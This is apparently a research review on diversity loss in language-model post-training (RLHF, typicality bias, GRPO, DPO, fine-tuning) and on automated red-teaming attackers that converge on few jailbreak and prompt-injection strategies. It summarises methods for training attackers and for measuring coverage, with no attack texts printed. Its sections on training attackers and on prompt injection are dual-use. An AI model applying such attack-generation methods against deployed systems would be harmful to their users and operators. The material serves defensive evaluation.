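Under the same formula, a slight majority among raters can have a large effect on a model's outputs. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers a question on which 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% prefer another. A perfectly accurate reward model gives the first answer a slightly higher reward, so without a penalty, the best strategy is to give that answer every time. Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for cases like this, where a trained model virtually disregards a minority preference.

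With a penalty of weight β, the final odds of the majority answer are its starting odds multiplied by (51/49) to the power 1/β. If the starting model is evenly split, β = 1 reproduces the raters' 51/49 split. At β = 0.02 the model gives the majority answer 88% of the time, and at β = 0.01 it does so 98% of the time.

Even β = 1 matches the raters' split between two answers only if the starting model gives both equally often. If 70% of raters prefer one answer and the starting model already gives it 80% of the time, the trained model gives it about 90% of the time. If only 40% of raters prefer an answer but the starting model gives it 90% of the time, the trained model still gives it 86% of the time. These effects occur even if the reward model has no errors.

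It is less clear how often this happens to real opinions. Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of responses with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and found that the starting model often assigned one response a vastly higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect response length is partly responsible, because each extra token multiplies the response's probability by a number below one. An opinion also has thousands of possible wordings, and its probability is the sum of theirs, so extreme odds between two particular texts don't imply extreme odds between two opinions.

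A 51% preference for one answer can come from raters who are divided or from raters who barely care which answer they choose. The reward model learns the same gap in both cases, although losing the second answer is much more harmful when raters are divided.

### Raters like familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that human raters favor some answers over others of equal quality. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have encountered before and to judge easily processed text as truer and better. If raters do the same when comparing responses, familiar responses earn extra reward. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias.

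They use a base model's log-probability as a measure of how typical a text is, and write the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log π_ref(y)

where r_true is the response's actual merit and α is the strength of the bias. (They also include a noise term that cancels out.) Inserting this into the formula for the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp( r_true(y)/β )

For answers of equal merit, only the first factor matters. With α/β = 5, it raises the starting probabilities to the sixth power. A 60/40 split has odds of 1.5 to 1, and 1.5⁶ is about 11.4, so the split becomes about 92/8. This is equivalent to sampling whole answers at a temperature of 1/6. Without the bias, the split would stay at 60/40.

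The researchers tested for the bias using HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings of each response's correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the response with the higher log-probability per token under a base model tended to receive the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. Each increase of one standard deviation in the log-probability difference multiplied a response's odds of being rated more helpful by 1.42 to 1.47. In a larger analysis of 28,283 pairs that adjusted for correctness instead of matching on it, α was 0.46 to 0.49.

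A broader check covered five base models and four preference datasets, using 2,500 pairs from each dataset. The base models gave the preferred response a higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs. The lowest figure is within sampling error of 50%, but the overall pattern is clear. The preferences in one of the datasets came from GPT-4, so the pattern isn't purely a fact about human psychology.

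α may overstate the effect because matching answers on correctness does not control for clarity, organisation or tone. A confusing answer is probably less likely under a base model and also less helpful, so part of α may measure real quality.

The other problem is that the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, whereas the HelpSteer test used the average per token. Inserting α = 0.57 and β = 0.05 directly gives an exponent of 12.4. For 200-token responses, however, a bias of 0.57 per unit of *average* log-probability corresponds to an exponent of only about 1.06. That can still matter, since whole responses often differ enormously in probability, but the 92/8 example is an illustration of the mechanism, not an estimate for any real model. *Verbalized Sampling* provides much stronger evidence that the bias exists in the data than of how much repetition it causes.

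### Does training overshoot its target?

The formula describes where ideal training ends, but actual training can end elsewhere. GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to pick 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both answers equally. With plain training, all but one run ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured.

The target distribution would have kept the starting model's odds of choosing 1 over 2. It can't explain the runs that settled on 2, and it explains the runs that settled on 1 only if the starting model almost never chose 2. Something in the training process must have added to the imbalance.

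Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. A common answer appears in more of the training samples, so it gets more reinforcement than an equally good rare answer. In an idealised model with a separate adjustable score for each outcome, they derive

d/dt log( p_i / p_j ) = p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j

Here p_i is the current probability of outcome i, and a_i is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average reward.

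Suppose answer A has a probability of 50%, answer B 10%, and wrong answers 40%. A and B each earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers earn 0, so the average reward is 0.6 and A and B both have an advantage of 0.4. The push is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 for A but only 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 for B, so A becomes more likely relative to B even though it is no better. Under the equation, the odds of A to B rise from 5:1 to about 11:1 by the time wrong answers have fallen to 10%, and to about 33:1 when they have fallen to 1%.

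Sinha and colleagues demonstrate the effect on a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. The standard algorithm, GRPO, reached both destinations early in training but later went to the 35-path one nearly 100% of the time, despite a bonus for randomness. Choosing evenly among all 42 paths would have led there 83% of the time.

The paper's claim that collapse is inevitable is too strong. By its own equation, the odds between answers don't change if all outcomes have the same reward, because every advantage is zero. The drift requires some worse answers, and it slows as they disappear. A KL penalty also changes the objective, and GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the exact gradient then points towards π*. The penalty should therefore eventually return the odds to their starting values. In practice this effect is weak when β is small, and a model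 that no longer produces an answer gets no direct feedback on it.

More realistic training runs can reduce diversity much less. When GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model on real user requests with GRPO, its embedding diversity fell only from 0.220 to 0.193. The number of distinct kinds of answer among ten responses hardly changed, going from 4.01 to 3.96. The starting model had already been through post-training, so it may have had less diversity to lose.

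### The dispute about KL divergence

Another explanation is the form of the KL divergence. The usual version, reverse KL, penalises a model for producing outputs that are rare in the target, but hardly penalises it for missing part of the target. Forward KL does the opposite. *Beyond Mode Collapse* attributes the loss of diversity to this property of reverse KL, and *The Choice of Divergence* (Li and colleagues, 2026) also treats the choice as a key to the problem.

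GX-Chen and colleagues disagree. The difference between the two versions of KL matters when a model is too simple to represent its target and has to leave something out. A language model is flexible enough to represent the target, so both versions have their minimum there. In their experiments, plain training collapsed with either penalty. Xiao and colleagues also show that replacing KL with other divergences from the same broad family doesn't remove the starting model's influence.

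The two views conflict less than they seem. GX-Chen and colleagues mainly describe the end point of training, and the choice of divergence can still affect how training gets there. *Beyond Mode Collapse* describes a model that keeps reinforcing the first successful solution it finds, which closely resembles the feedback loop that Sinha and colleagues describe. But the paper's proposed remedy changes both the target distribution and the divergence, so an improvement would not show which change was responsible.

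### Fine-tuning on a few teachers

In the Olmo 3 Think models, most of the loss of diversity occurred during supervised fine-tuning. None of the mechanisms above can directly explain that loss, because supervised fine-tuning involves no reward and no KL penalty.

Fine-tuning raises the probability of the example responses. If each prompt comes with a single response, the loss is lowest when the model assigns that response a probability of one, as Dierking and colleagues point out. If a prompt comes with many different responses, the loss is lowest when the model reproduces their proportions. Fine-tuning therefore tends to reproduce the diversity of its training data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) supports this view, reporting that fine-tuning has no built-in bias towards collapse and can move a model's diversity towards the desired level from either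 direction.

The training data for the Think models varied little because only two teacher models wrote it, and a model trained to imitate them also picks up their habits. Karouzos and colleagues found that diversity fell more on tasks where one solution method dominates. After fine-tuning, Think kept 36% of the base model's diversity on school arithmetic but 54% on geometry. Memorised test questions probably don't explain the loss, because diversity fell on all 15 tasks, and nine of them had at most 2% overlap with the training data.

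In the Instruct line, a second, broader round of fine-tuning restored a median of 40% of the diversity that the first had removed, which is some evidence that the data matter more than the method. But the two datasets differ in more than their number of sources, and nobody has varied only the number of teachers, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

Fine-tuning on one-sided examples can shift a model's answers very quickly. Dierking and colleagues fine-tuned three models on multiple-choice questions about cultural values, where the given answer always came from one side of a disagreement. Within a small fraction of the first pass through the data, the models chose that side on nearly all new questions, including those on topics absent from training.

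### How DPO suppresses the rejected answer

DPO has an additional weakness. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l, it minimises

−log σ( β · [ log( π(w)/π_ref(w) ) − log( π(l)/π_ref(l) ) ] )

where σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms. It falls when w becomes more likely, but also when l becomes less likely.

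Suppose the preferred response w and the rejected response l each start at a probability of 10%, and training moves w to 8% and l to 1%. The loss improves because w is now eight times as likely as l, even though both have become rarer. The remaining 11 percentage points go to other responses that weren't part of the comparison. If l was a good answer that raters liked slightly less, the model now rarely produces a valid alternative.

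Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier research on both halves of this process, the gradient imbalance that suppresses rejected responses and the shift of probability towards unintended outputs. In their own results, DPO doesn't always reduce diversity, and it slightly increased Think's diversity on three mathematics and coding tasks. The experiment doesn't show how much of Instruct's larger loss of diversity at this stage came from suppression and how much from the ordinary effect of small reward gaps.

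### Which explanations combine, and how to separate them

Most of these mechanisms multiply one another's effects, so several modest shifts can produce a large one. For example, a base model might split 60/40 between two equally good answers. Fine-tuning on a few teachers shifts the split to 70/30, or odds of 2.33 to 1. RLHF starts from this fine-tuned model, but the raters' preference for typical text still follows the base model, so with α/β = 1 it multiplies the odds by the base model's own odds of 1.5. An accidental reward gap of 0.02 at β = 0.02 multiplies them by another 2.72. The final odds are 9.5 to 1, or about 90/10.

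The explanations disagree about what should happen when an automatic check gives every correct answer the same reward.

| Explanation | Prediction for the odds between two correct answers |
|---|---|
| Concentrated target (GX-Chen and colleagues) | They stay as they were in the starting model |
| Typicality bias (Zhang and colleagues) | No change, because no raters are involved |
| Expected-return training (Sinha and colleagues) | The more common answer pulls ahead |
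| Narrow fine-tuning data | They shift before reinforcement learning begins |

The random-number task and the grid both favour some overshoot beyond the target, but they are toy problems. Olmo 3 provides a larger, less controlled test. Its reinforcement-learning stage used no KL penalty, so any mixture of correct answers would have scored equally well and nothing kept the model close to its starting probabilities. Average diversity still changed only slightly at this stage in all three lines, which suggests that collapse is not inevitable, though longer training might have produced a different result. On this evidence, the fine-tuning data reduced diversity more than the reward did, although at least one of the teachers, DeepSeek-R1, had been through reinforcement learning and may have passed on its effects.

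A cleaner experiment would start with a model whose odds of producing each of several correct solutions are known, reward all of those solutions equally, and track the odds during long training runs at several values of β. Steady odds would support the target explanation, while a growing lead for the most common solution would support Sinha and colleagues, especially if a larger β reversed the trend.

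Typicality bias needs a different test because it enters through human preferences. Researchers could estimate α for a reward model, subtract the typicality term from the reward, and train a second model with everything else unchanged. The difference in diversity between the two models would measure how much the bias reduces diversity. The subtraction would also remove any real quality that correlates with typicality, so researchers would have to compare the quality of the models' answers too.

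## Do automated attackers converge on a few attacks?

Attack generators tend to converge when developers train them only to succeed. In the most closely documented case, three attackers kept 61–63% of their initial variety while the success rate of their first attempts rose from 0–4% to 58–85%. Developers can preserve more variety by changing the defenders, the goals or the reward, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for convergence.

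Developers use models to write attacks because people can't write enough of them. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), which introduces an automated attacker of the same name, explains that human red-teaming takes a lot of time and can't supply the volume and diversity of attacks that robustness training requires. But automated attackers often repeat known strategies or produce novel attacks that don't work, according to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*.

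An attack generator can be repetitive for two reasons. It is usually a post-trained model, so post-training may already have made its outputs less diverse. Developers then often train it further to make its attacks succeed, which can reduce diversity again. Measuring the first effect would require giving the same red-teaming prompts to a base model and its post-trained version. The experiments below mostly measure the second effect, because nearly all of them start with a post-trained attacker.

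### Narrowing in three training runs

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to attack a defender, Microsoft's smaller Phi-4-mini. For each of 96 harmful requests from a public benchmark, the attacker wrote 16 attacks, the defender answered them, and a classifier labeled each attack a success or a failure. Tava then updated the attacker with GRPO. Each run had 24 attacker updates, and after every second one, Tava used DPO to train the defender to refuse attacks that had worked.

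An attack received a reward of 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages by subtracting the average over the 16 attacks on the same request and dividing by their standard deviation. If one attack in 16 succeeds, it gets an advantage of almost 4 and each failure gets about −0.25. If eight succeed, each success gets about 1 and each failure about −1. The calculation doesn't depend on how an attack succeeded, so if a familiar trick and a new one both work on the same request, they get the same advantage.

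The study's main measure is attack diversity retention (ADR). After each update, the attacker wrote eight attacks on each of 26 requests from outside its training set. If d_b is the mean pairwise embedding distance between the attacks on request b,

ADR = Σ d_b(trained attacker) / Σ d_b(untrained attacker)

ADR measures per-prompt diversity. An ADR of 1 means the attacker has kept all of its initial diversity, and 0.75 means it has lost a quarter.

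| Run | ADR | ADR at matched length | First attempts that succeed, before → after | Largest family's share of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 4% → 85% | 79% |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0% → 58% | 63% |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0% → 77% | 32% |

The last column comes from the final batch of training attacks, which software sorted into seven broad families. The other columns come from a separate check after the last round.

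The loss of variety took time to appear. In Run 1, ADR rose to 1.41 after the first update and stayed above 1 for eight updates. In Run 2, it reached 1.66 after the second update. When Tava checked Run 1 after four rounds, first attempts already succeeded 42% of the time and ADR was still 1.08. A developer who stopped there would have concluded that training for success did not reduce variety.

Part of the measured loss comes from attacks getting longer. Longer attacks tended to have more similar embeddings, and the average attack roughly doubled in length in two of the runs. Comparing only pairs of similar length raises the final ADR to 0.68–0.72, so length accounts for about a fifth of the loss. The adjustment may be incomplete, because in those two runs nearly all the later pairs fall in the longest band, which has no upper limit.

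Runs 1 and 3 have the same ADR, but Run 1 relied mainly on one family of attacks, while in Run 3 four families each supplied between 17% and 32% of the successes. Attacks can also become less varied within families, even when a measure based only on families shows an improvement. A follow-up paper, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), found that in one of the three runs the mixture of families became more even, but the average distance between same-family attacks on the same request fell from 0.208 to 0.130.

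ADR also includes failed attacks, and almost all of the untrained attacker's attempts failed. Some of the lost variety could therefore be worthless, as with wrong answers in mathematics. Figures from the two studies allow a rough check. In the training batches, the spread of all attacks fell to 66–69% of its initial value. Successful attacks had 73–87% as much spread as all attacks at the start, and 80–92% as much at the end. Together, these figures imply that successful attacks kept roughly 70–75% of their own initial spread. Most of the loss therefore reflects narrowing among attacks that work, although the starting figures rest on few successes.

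The three runs agree closely, but they all used the same pair of models and the same 26 test requests. Tava also decided to end training after ADR had fallen below the study's threshold of 0.75, so the final results look somewhat more certain than they are.

### Is the defender or the reward responsible?

A defender that learns to refuse more and more attacks could force an attacker to use only the few that still work. The follow-up study tested this with one run in each of three conditions: the defender kept learning as before, the defender stayed frozen, or the defender kept learning but the attacker's learning rate was half as high.

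| Condition | ADR, iteration 12 | ADR, iteration 24 | Successful attacks, iteration 12 | Successful attacks, iteration 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender keeps learning | 0.891 | 0.552 | 50% | 84% |
| Defender frozen | 0.496 | 0.519 | 61% | 67% |
| Half learning rate | 0.995 | 0.705 | 16% | 53% |

The attacks narrowed earlier when the defender was frozen, which suggests that the defender's learning did not cause the narrowing. By iteration 24, the attackers had nearly the same ADR whether the defender was frozen or learning. A learning defender therefore seems to delay narrowing, perhaps because an attack stops earning rewards once the defender learns to refuse it.

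The gap at iteration 12 probably overstates the delay. The three earlier runs with a learning defender had ADRs of 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70 at the same stage, so the new run's 0.891 is unusually high. Chance differences between runs can also be large. The first two conditions were identical until the first defender update, after iteration 2, but their ADRs differed by 0.16 even then. The frozen-defender run also had two extremely large early updates, which may have made its narrowing start sooner.

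Tava attributes the narrowing mainly to the success-only reward. Successful attacks were more alike than attacks in general at every one of the 72 updates in the earlier runs. A new attack was also 10–15 percentage points more likely to succeed if the most similar attack from the previous iteration had succeeded, even when the defender was frozen. Rewarding success therefore favours a narrower group of attacks from the start, and the objective doesn't reward variety. This evidence is only correlational, since all the runs used the same reward.

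The result fits both main explanations for collapse under reinforcement learning. Attacks with the most common opening succeeded 5–16 percentage points more often than the others, and at the study's KL weight of 0.005, ideal training would overwhelmingly favor the more successful attacks even if the gap were only 5 points. The feedback loop that Sinha and colleagues describe, in which common successes get more reinforcement than rare ones, would also favor the most common opening. Tava did not measure how updates changed the probability of particular attacks, so the records aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

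By the last four iterations, 80–92% of the training attacks in the first two conditions began with the same four words. But a measure based on shared three-word sequences stayed within 4% of its starting value throughout. Post-trained Olmo models showed a similar difference between diversity of wording and diversity of meaning.

In the follow-up, before any red-team training, the attacker's texts for different requests were only about 10% further apart than its texts for the same request. Post-training may have given the model a standard way of writing attacks, or the benchmark's requests may be alike. Giving the same prompts to the base model would help to tell which.

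### Random wording doesn't produce new strategies

An obvious remedy is to keep the attacker's word choices random. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues tested this in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) after their own attackers converged on a few approaches. Their training method, AdvGRPO, rewards attacks for more than success alone and uses a KL weight of 0.1 for the attacker, 20 times the weight in Tava's experiments.

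Token entropy, the entropy of a model's next-token probabilities, tends to fall during reinforcement learning. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained three attackers for 200 steps. The first had no entropy control. The second received a bonus for higher entropy in the first five tokens, where the choice of strategy usually shows. The third used OPEFO, which adjusts the weight of each token's update to keep total entropy roughly level. Each attacker then wrote eight attacks for every test request.

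| Entropy control | Final token entropy | Embedding diversity | Word overlap between attacks (self-BLEU) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.02 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 83.9% |
| Bonus | 1.60 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 73.4% |
| OPEFO | 1.17 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 83.8% |

OPEFO kept entropy stable but left the dominant strategy in place. The bonus increased diversity modestly and lowered success by about ten points. When the researchers read samples, they found that the bonus mainly varied the surface presentation of the same underlying approach. The bonus was also hard to tune. Raising its maximum strength from 0.1 to 0.15 made entropy rise uncontrollably and the text become incoherent.

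A model can have high token entropy while using a single strategy, because the same idea can be worded in many ways. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that a remedy probably has to act on strategies or meanings. Their result for OPEFO is less decisive than it looks, though, because entropy was already close to balanced in that run, so the method made only small corrections. The experiment shows that collapse can happen even when entropy is stable, but it provides little evidence about how a stronger version of the method would perform.

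### Training against many defenders

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem at OpenAI. In preliminary experiments with a single defender, attackers often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies. They were also more likely to collapse when the defender didn't learn alongside them, which agrees with the early lead of Tava's frozen-defender run.

Wallace and colleagues' main remedy was to train the attacker against many defenders with different weaknesses. An attack that works on one defender may fail on another, so the attacker has a reason to probe each one before choosing a strategy. They trained an early version of the attacker against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks that worked on each defender against the other eight. The attacks didn't always transfer, which suggests that the attacker had found strategies specialised to particular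 defenders.

This doesn't contradict the finding that a learning defender only delays narrowing. At any moment, one attack may work best against a single defender, even if that attack changes over time, whereas a different attack may work best against each of nine defenders. But variety across defenders doesn't guarantee variety against any one of them, since an attacker with only one attack for each of the nine would still pass the transfer test.

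Wallace and colleagues read the final model's attacks and judged them strongly diverse across attempts, even within a single training environment. Human inspection can catch repetition that an embedding score misses, but it doesn't measure how much variety GPT-Red kept or show how it would compare with Tava's attackers.

### Separate goals and rewards for novelty

An earlier OpenAI project, *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), gave attackers different goals. A language model first turned a varied set of examples into specific goals, each with its own criterion for success. Reinforcement learning then trained an attacker to achieve them. The attacker also earned more reward for staying close to an example attack for its assigned goal. These examples didn't need to succeed, since their purpose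 was to keep attacks for different goals distinct.

In the multi-step version, the attacker made five attempts at each goal during training. From the second attempt onwards, its reward included a novelty term:

novelty = 1 − (highest similarity to any earlier attempt)

If a new attack has similarities of 0.4 and 0.9 to two earlier ones, its novelty is 0.1, because only the closest match counts. The attacker therefore can't earn a high reward by copying one past attempt, even if the new attack differs from most of the others. Another version removes the part of each embedding that reflects the goal before computing similarity, so that the reward depends on style. Training multiplies success, novelty and the other terms together, so a novel attack that fails completely earns nothing.

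The table shows the results on requests that violate safety policies. Diversity is based on average embedding distance. Each figure is averaged over ten attempts per goal and, for the trained attackers, over three training runs.

| Attacker | Diversity | Style diversity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with one example, no training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Reward for success only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
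| Success plus a curiosity bonus | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Separate goals | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| Separate goals and novelty | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| Separate goals and novelty of style | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

Training for success alone removed more than 90% of the untrained attacker's diversity. The two versions with a novelty reward kept around 60% of it and still succeeded in most attempts. This is the clearest evidence that changing the reward can reduce the loss of diversity, and it supports Tava's suspicion about success-only rewards.

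The separate goals contributed less than the design suggests. On this task, the reward combined the specific criterion with a general classifier of unsafe text, and the attackers mostly learned to trigger the classifier. The attacks met the specific criteria only 15% of the time with separate goals alone and 3% with the novelty rewards. Much of the remaining variety probably came from the similarity and novelty terms.

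A second task involved prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a web page or other material that an AI system reads. Only the goal-specific criteria determined success. Overall diversity fell slightly, from 0.23 with prompting to 0.20–0.21 after training, while success rose from 2% to 32–42%. But these diversity scores pool attacks with different goals, so some of the diversity comes from the goals themselves. Style diversity fell more, from 0.78 to 0.50–0.62. Among the trained attackers, it was highest when the reward targeted style.

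Attackers can also exploit rewards for diversity. Beutel and colleagues penalised length after finding that attackers could raise their measured diversity by adding arbitrary text. The curiosity bonus, which penalises similarity to attacks from earlier batches, produced attacks that scored as diverse but looked fairly uniform to people. Its success rate, 69% in the table, had a standard deviation of 42 percentage points across runs, so the method is very unreliable.

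### Archives and similarity filters

A developer can organise the search so that different kinds of attack don't compete, instead of rewarding variety during training. Rainbow Teaming, a method from 2024, stores attacks in a grid of fixed styles and topics, with one attack for each combination. A new attack replaces the old one only if it works better for the same combination.

With ten styles and ten topics, a full archive would contain 100 attacks, each in a different cell. But the archive can't reveal a style that nobody listed, and attacks in neighbouring cells may use nearly the same text. Beutel and colleagues point out that the method requires people to specify more of the kinds of diversity in advance. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) say in *Stable-GFlowNet* that archive methods also often struggle to find the strongest attacks, because they depend on how well an untrained generator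 follows instructions.

A simpler method still is a similarity filter, which compares each new item with those already in the collection and discards it if the similarity is above a threshold. Developers can use it for attacks and for test scenarios, which are situations a model writes to find out how another model behaves. The filter removes repetition from the final set but doesn't make the generator's output more varied, so rare kinds of scenario stay just as hard to find.

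The effect of filtering out near-duplicates depends heavily on the similarity threshold. At a cosine similarity of 0.95, the share of near-duplicates at the end of Tava's first three runs was only 13–21%, although overall spread had fallen by more than a third. A filter at that threshold would have removed the most obvious copies but left most of the narrowing. A lower threshold would catch more repetition but might also discard attacks that share a subject but use different strategies.

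### Sampling in proportion to reward

Kwon and colleagues change the distribution that training aims for. They use a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which trains a model to produce each output y with a probability proportional to its reward R(y):

π(y) = R(y) / Z

Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible outputs. Considering only two attacks, with rewards of 0.9 and 0.8, the first should appear 53% of the time and the second 47%. An attacker that maximised its reward would always choose the first.

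Earlier GFlowNet attackers had to estimate Z during training, and bad estimates made them unstable and prone to collapse. Kwon and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing two attacks at a time and minimising

[ log( π(y₁)/π(y₂) ) − log( R(y₁)/R(y₂) ) ]²

Comparing attacks in pairs cancels the normalizing constant, Z. The loss is zero for every pair only if the probabilities of all attacks are proportional to their rewards, so the training target is the same as the earlier GFlowNet's. The new method produced 134 unique attacks, compared with 17 for the earlier GFlowNet, and had a 92% success rate.

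The theory guarantees variety of texts, which is weaker than variety of strategies. Suppose two strategies are equally effective, but one has 1,000 possible wordings and the other has ten. Under proportional sampling, the first gets 100 times as much total probability. Gibberish is a danger for the same reason, because there is far more of it than sensible text. Toxicity classifiers sometimes score gibberish at 0.2 or 0.3, which could draw the attacker towards it. Kwon and colleagues therefore give no reward to a text if its least likely tokens are too improbable under a reference model. They also ignore pairs of texts with nearly equal rewards, since the difference may be noise.

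### Can success and variety rise together?

Training attackers to succeed doesn't always make their attacks much less varied. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B against several target models. The method raised success on the training goals from 34% to 85%, and the best trained attackers' successful attacks were on average only slightly less diverse than the untrained model's. Among the trained attackers, those with higher success rates also produced more diverse successful attacks.

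The prompts are a likely reason. A larger model generated specific examples of each goal and suggested ways to approach it, and the researchers combined these into 36,220 training prompts. The attacks often followed the suggestions. Bullwinkel and colleagues had proposed training with several system prompts as a possible remedy but hadn't tried it. This result is some evidence for the general idea.

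It is weaker evidence against narrowing on a single prompt, because Padmakumar and colleagues measured diversity for each goal, across prompts with different examples and suggestions. A trained attacker could score well by following varied instructions even if it gave almost the same answer each time it saw the same prompt. Counting only successful attacks may also explain part of the link between diversity and success. An attacker that succeeds with only a few of the suggested approaches will look narrow, and a better one will look more varied because more of its attempts are counted.

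The researchers also tried adding an explicit diversity reward. This sometimes produced an attacker that was both more diverse and more successful on unfamiliar goals, but it also made training less stable, and some runs ended with very poor attackers. Beutel and colleagues similarly found that results varied between runs and were sensitive to the reward's design. Anyone who uses such a reward should expect to train several attackers, compare their success and diversity, and read samples from each before relying on one.

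## What does a narrow set of attacks miss?

A narrow set of attacks can prove that a system is vulnerable, but it can't show that the system resists other kinds of attack. A test that misses the system's weakest point makes it look safer than it is, because an attacker needs only one method that works. Developers who train a model on narrow attacks may also leave those weak points in place, although the direct evidence for this is weaker than the argument for it.

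### Robustness as a worst case

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, put the argument formally. Let A be the set of all kinds of attack and T the kinds that a test includes. For each kind c, let R_c be the share of scenarios in which the target survives a best-effort attacker who uses only that kind. Then

min R_c over T ≥ min R_c over A

The inequality always holds because every kind in T is also in A, so leaving out kinds of attack can make the worst case look better but never worse. Suppose a model survives 95% of scenarios against one kind of attack, 90% against another and 40% against a third. A test without the third kind gives a worst case of 90%, but an attacker who knows about that kind will succeed in 60% of scenarios.

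The inequality doesn't show how large the error is, but Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google DeepMind result in which it was substantial. With 150 attempts per scenario, Gemini 3.8 Flash survived a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker had to use one particular technique. The general attacker evidently did not get the most out of that technique, so letting an attacker try anything doesn't ensure that every technique is tested fully.

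The worst case matters most for security, because an attacker can look for a method that works and repeat it. For accidental failures, frequency also matters, and a common minor fault may do more harm than a rare serious one.

### An example with 50 kinds of failure

Suppose a system can fail in 50 different ways, and each attack targets one of them and always triggers it. Two generators write 1,000 attacks each. One, the even generator, chooses among all 50 kinds with equal probability, so its chance of missing any given kind is 0.98 to the power 1,000, or about two in a billion.

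The narrow generator puts 99% of its attacks on three kinds and spreads the remaining 1% over the other 47. Each attack then has a probability of 0.01/47, or about 0.0002, of testing a given rare kind. The chance of testing it at least once in 1,000 attacks is

1 − (1 − 0.01/47)^1000 ≈ 0.19

On average, the narrow generator finds the three common kinds and about nine of the other 47, or 12 in all.

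| | Even generator | Narrow generator |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 100% | 100% |
| Kinds found in 1,000 attacks | 50 | 12 |
| Attacks needed to miss only one kind on average | about 190 | about 18,000 |
| Kinds found in 1,000 attacks if one attack in ten works | 43 | 4 |

Both generators have the same success rate, so that figure doesn't show that one of them missed 38 kinds of failure. With more attacks, the narrow generator finds new kinds only slowly. In the last row, where attacks don't always work, it finds hardly any beyond the three it tries most often.

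### When success rate and coverage disagree

Damianakis and Psounis compared two real searches on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which AI agents may read prompt injections while using tools. Each of its 949 scenarios pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. Both searches targeted Qwen3.6-35B and had up to 529 attempts per scenario. One search kept refining a hand-written attack that comes with the benchmark. The other used a taxonomy of 132 entries, grouped under 34 broader techniques. It tried an attack for each entry and then reworked the failures.

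| Search | Scenarios broken | Techniques that worked by attempt 100 | Techniques that worked by attempt 529 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refining one attack | 67.0% | 20 | 20 |
| Working through the taxonomy | 42.9% | 24 | 31 |

The broader search covered more techniques than the narrower one, even though it broke about 230 fewer scenarios and coverage usually grows with the number of successes. The narrower search found no new technique after its first 100 attempts.

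Damianakis and Psounis developed the taxonomy themselves and used it both to guide the broad search and to score it, which gives that search an advantage in the comparison. To reduce this advantage, they had a language model label every successful attack from its text alone. They also compared the broad search with three attackers from other research groups, measuring diversity with embeddings instead of the taxonomy. The broad search was the most diverse on scenarios that the benchmark's own attack had failed to break. Across all scenarios, one of the other attackers was equally diverse when measured with one embedding model and more diverse when measured with another.

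The broad search found few additional vulnerable scenarios. With up to 601 attempts, the narrow search broke 68.2% of the scenarios, and combining the two searches raised this to 70.6%, or about two dozen more. The narrow search was therefore almost enough to show where the agent was vulnerable, but it missed many of the techniques that worked. Because 99% of its successes shared a technique with its starting attack, a developer who blocked those techniques would have known little about which attacks still worked.

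Success rates can also mislead in comparisons of defences. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage alongside success because a high success rate may come from repeated use of one weakness. It counts each distinct combination of consequence, method and environment as a vulnerability. According to results from this work cited by Damianakis and Psounis, a search that only followed up promising leads succeeded 45.5% of the time and found 24 vulnerabilities, while a search that only explored succeeded 40.0% of the time and found 81. Of three defences, the one that lowered the success rate most removed 12.5% of the vulnerabilities, while another removed 18.8%. None reduced the number of attack methods that worked.

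Coverage is a plain count, so it doesn't show whether a failure is rare or frequent. If a technique never succeeds, the target may resist it or the attacker may have used it badly. In *AUTOPI*, three techniques that never worked for the broad search did work for at least one of the other attackers.

### Defences trained on narrow attacks

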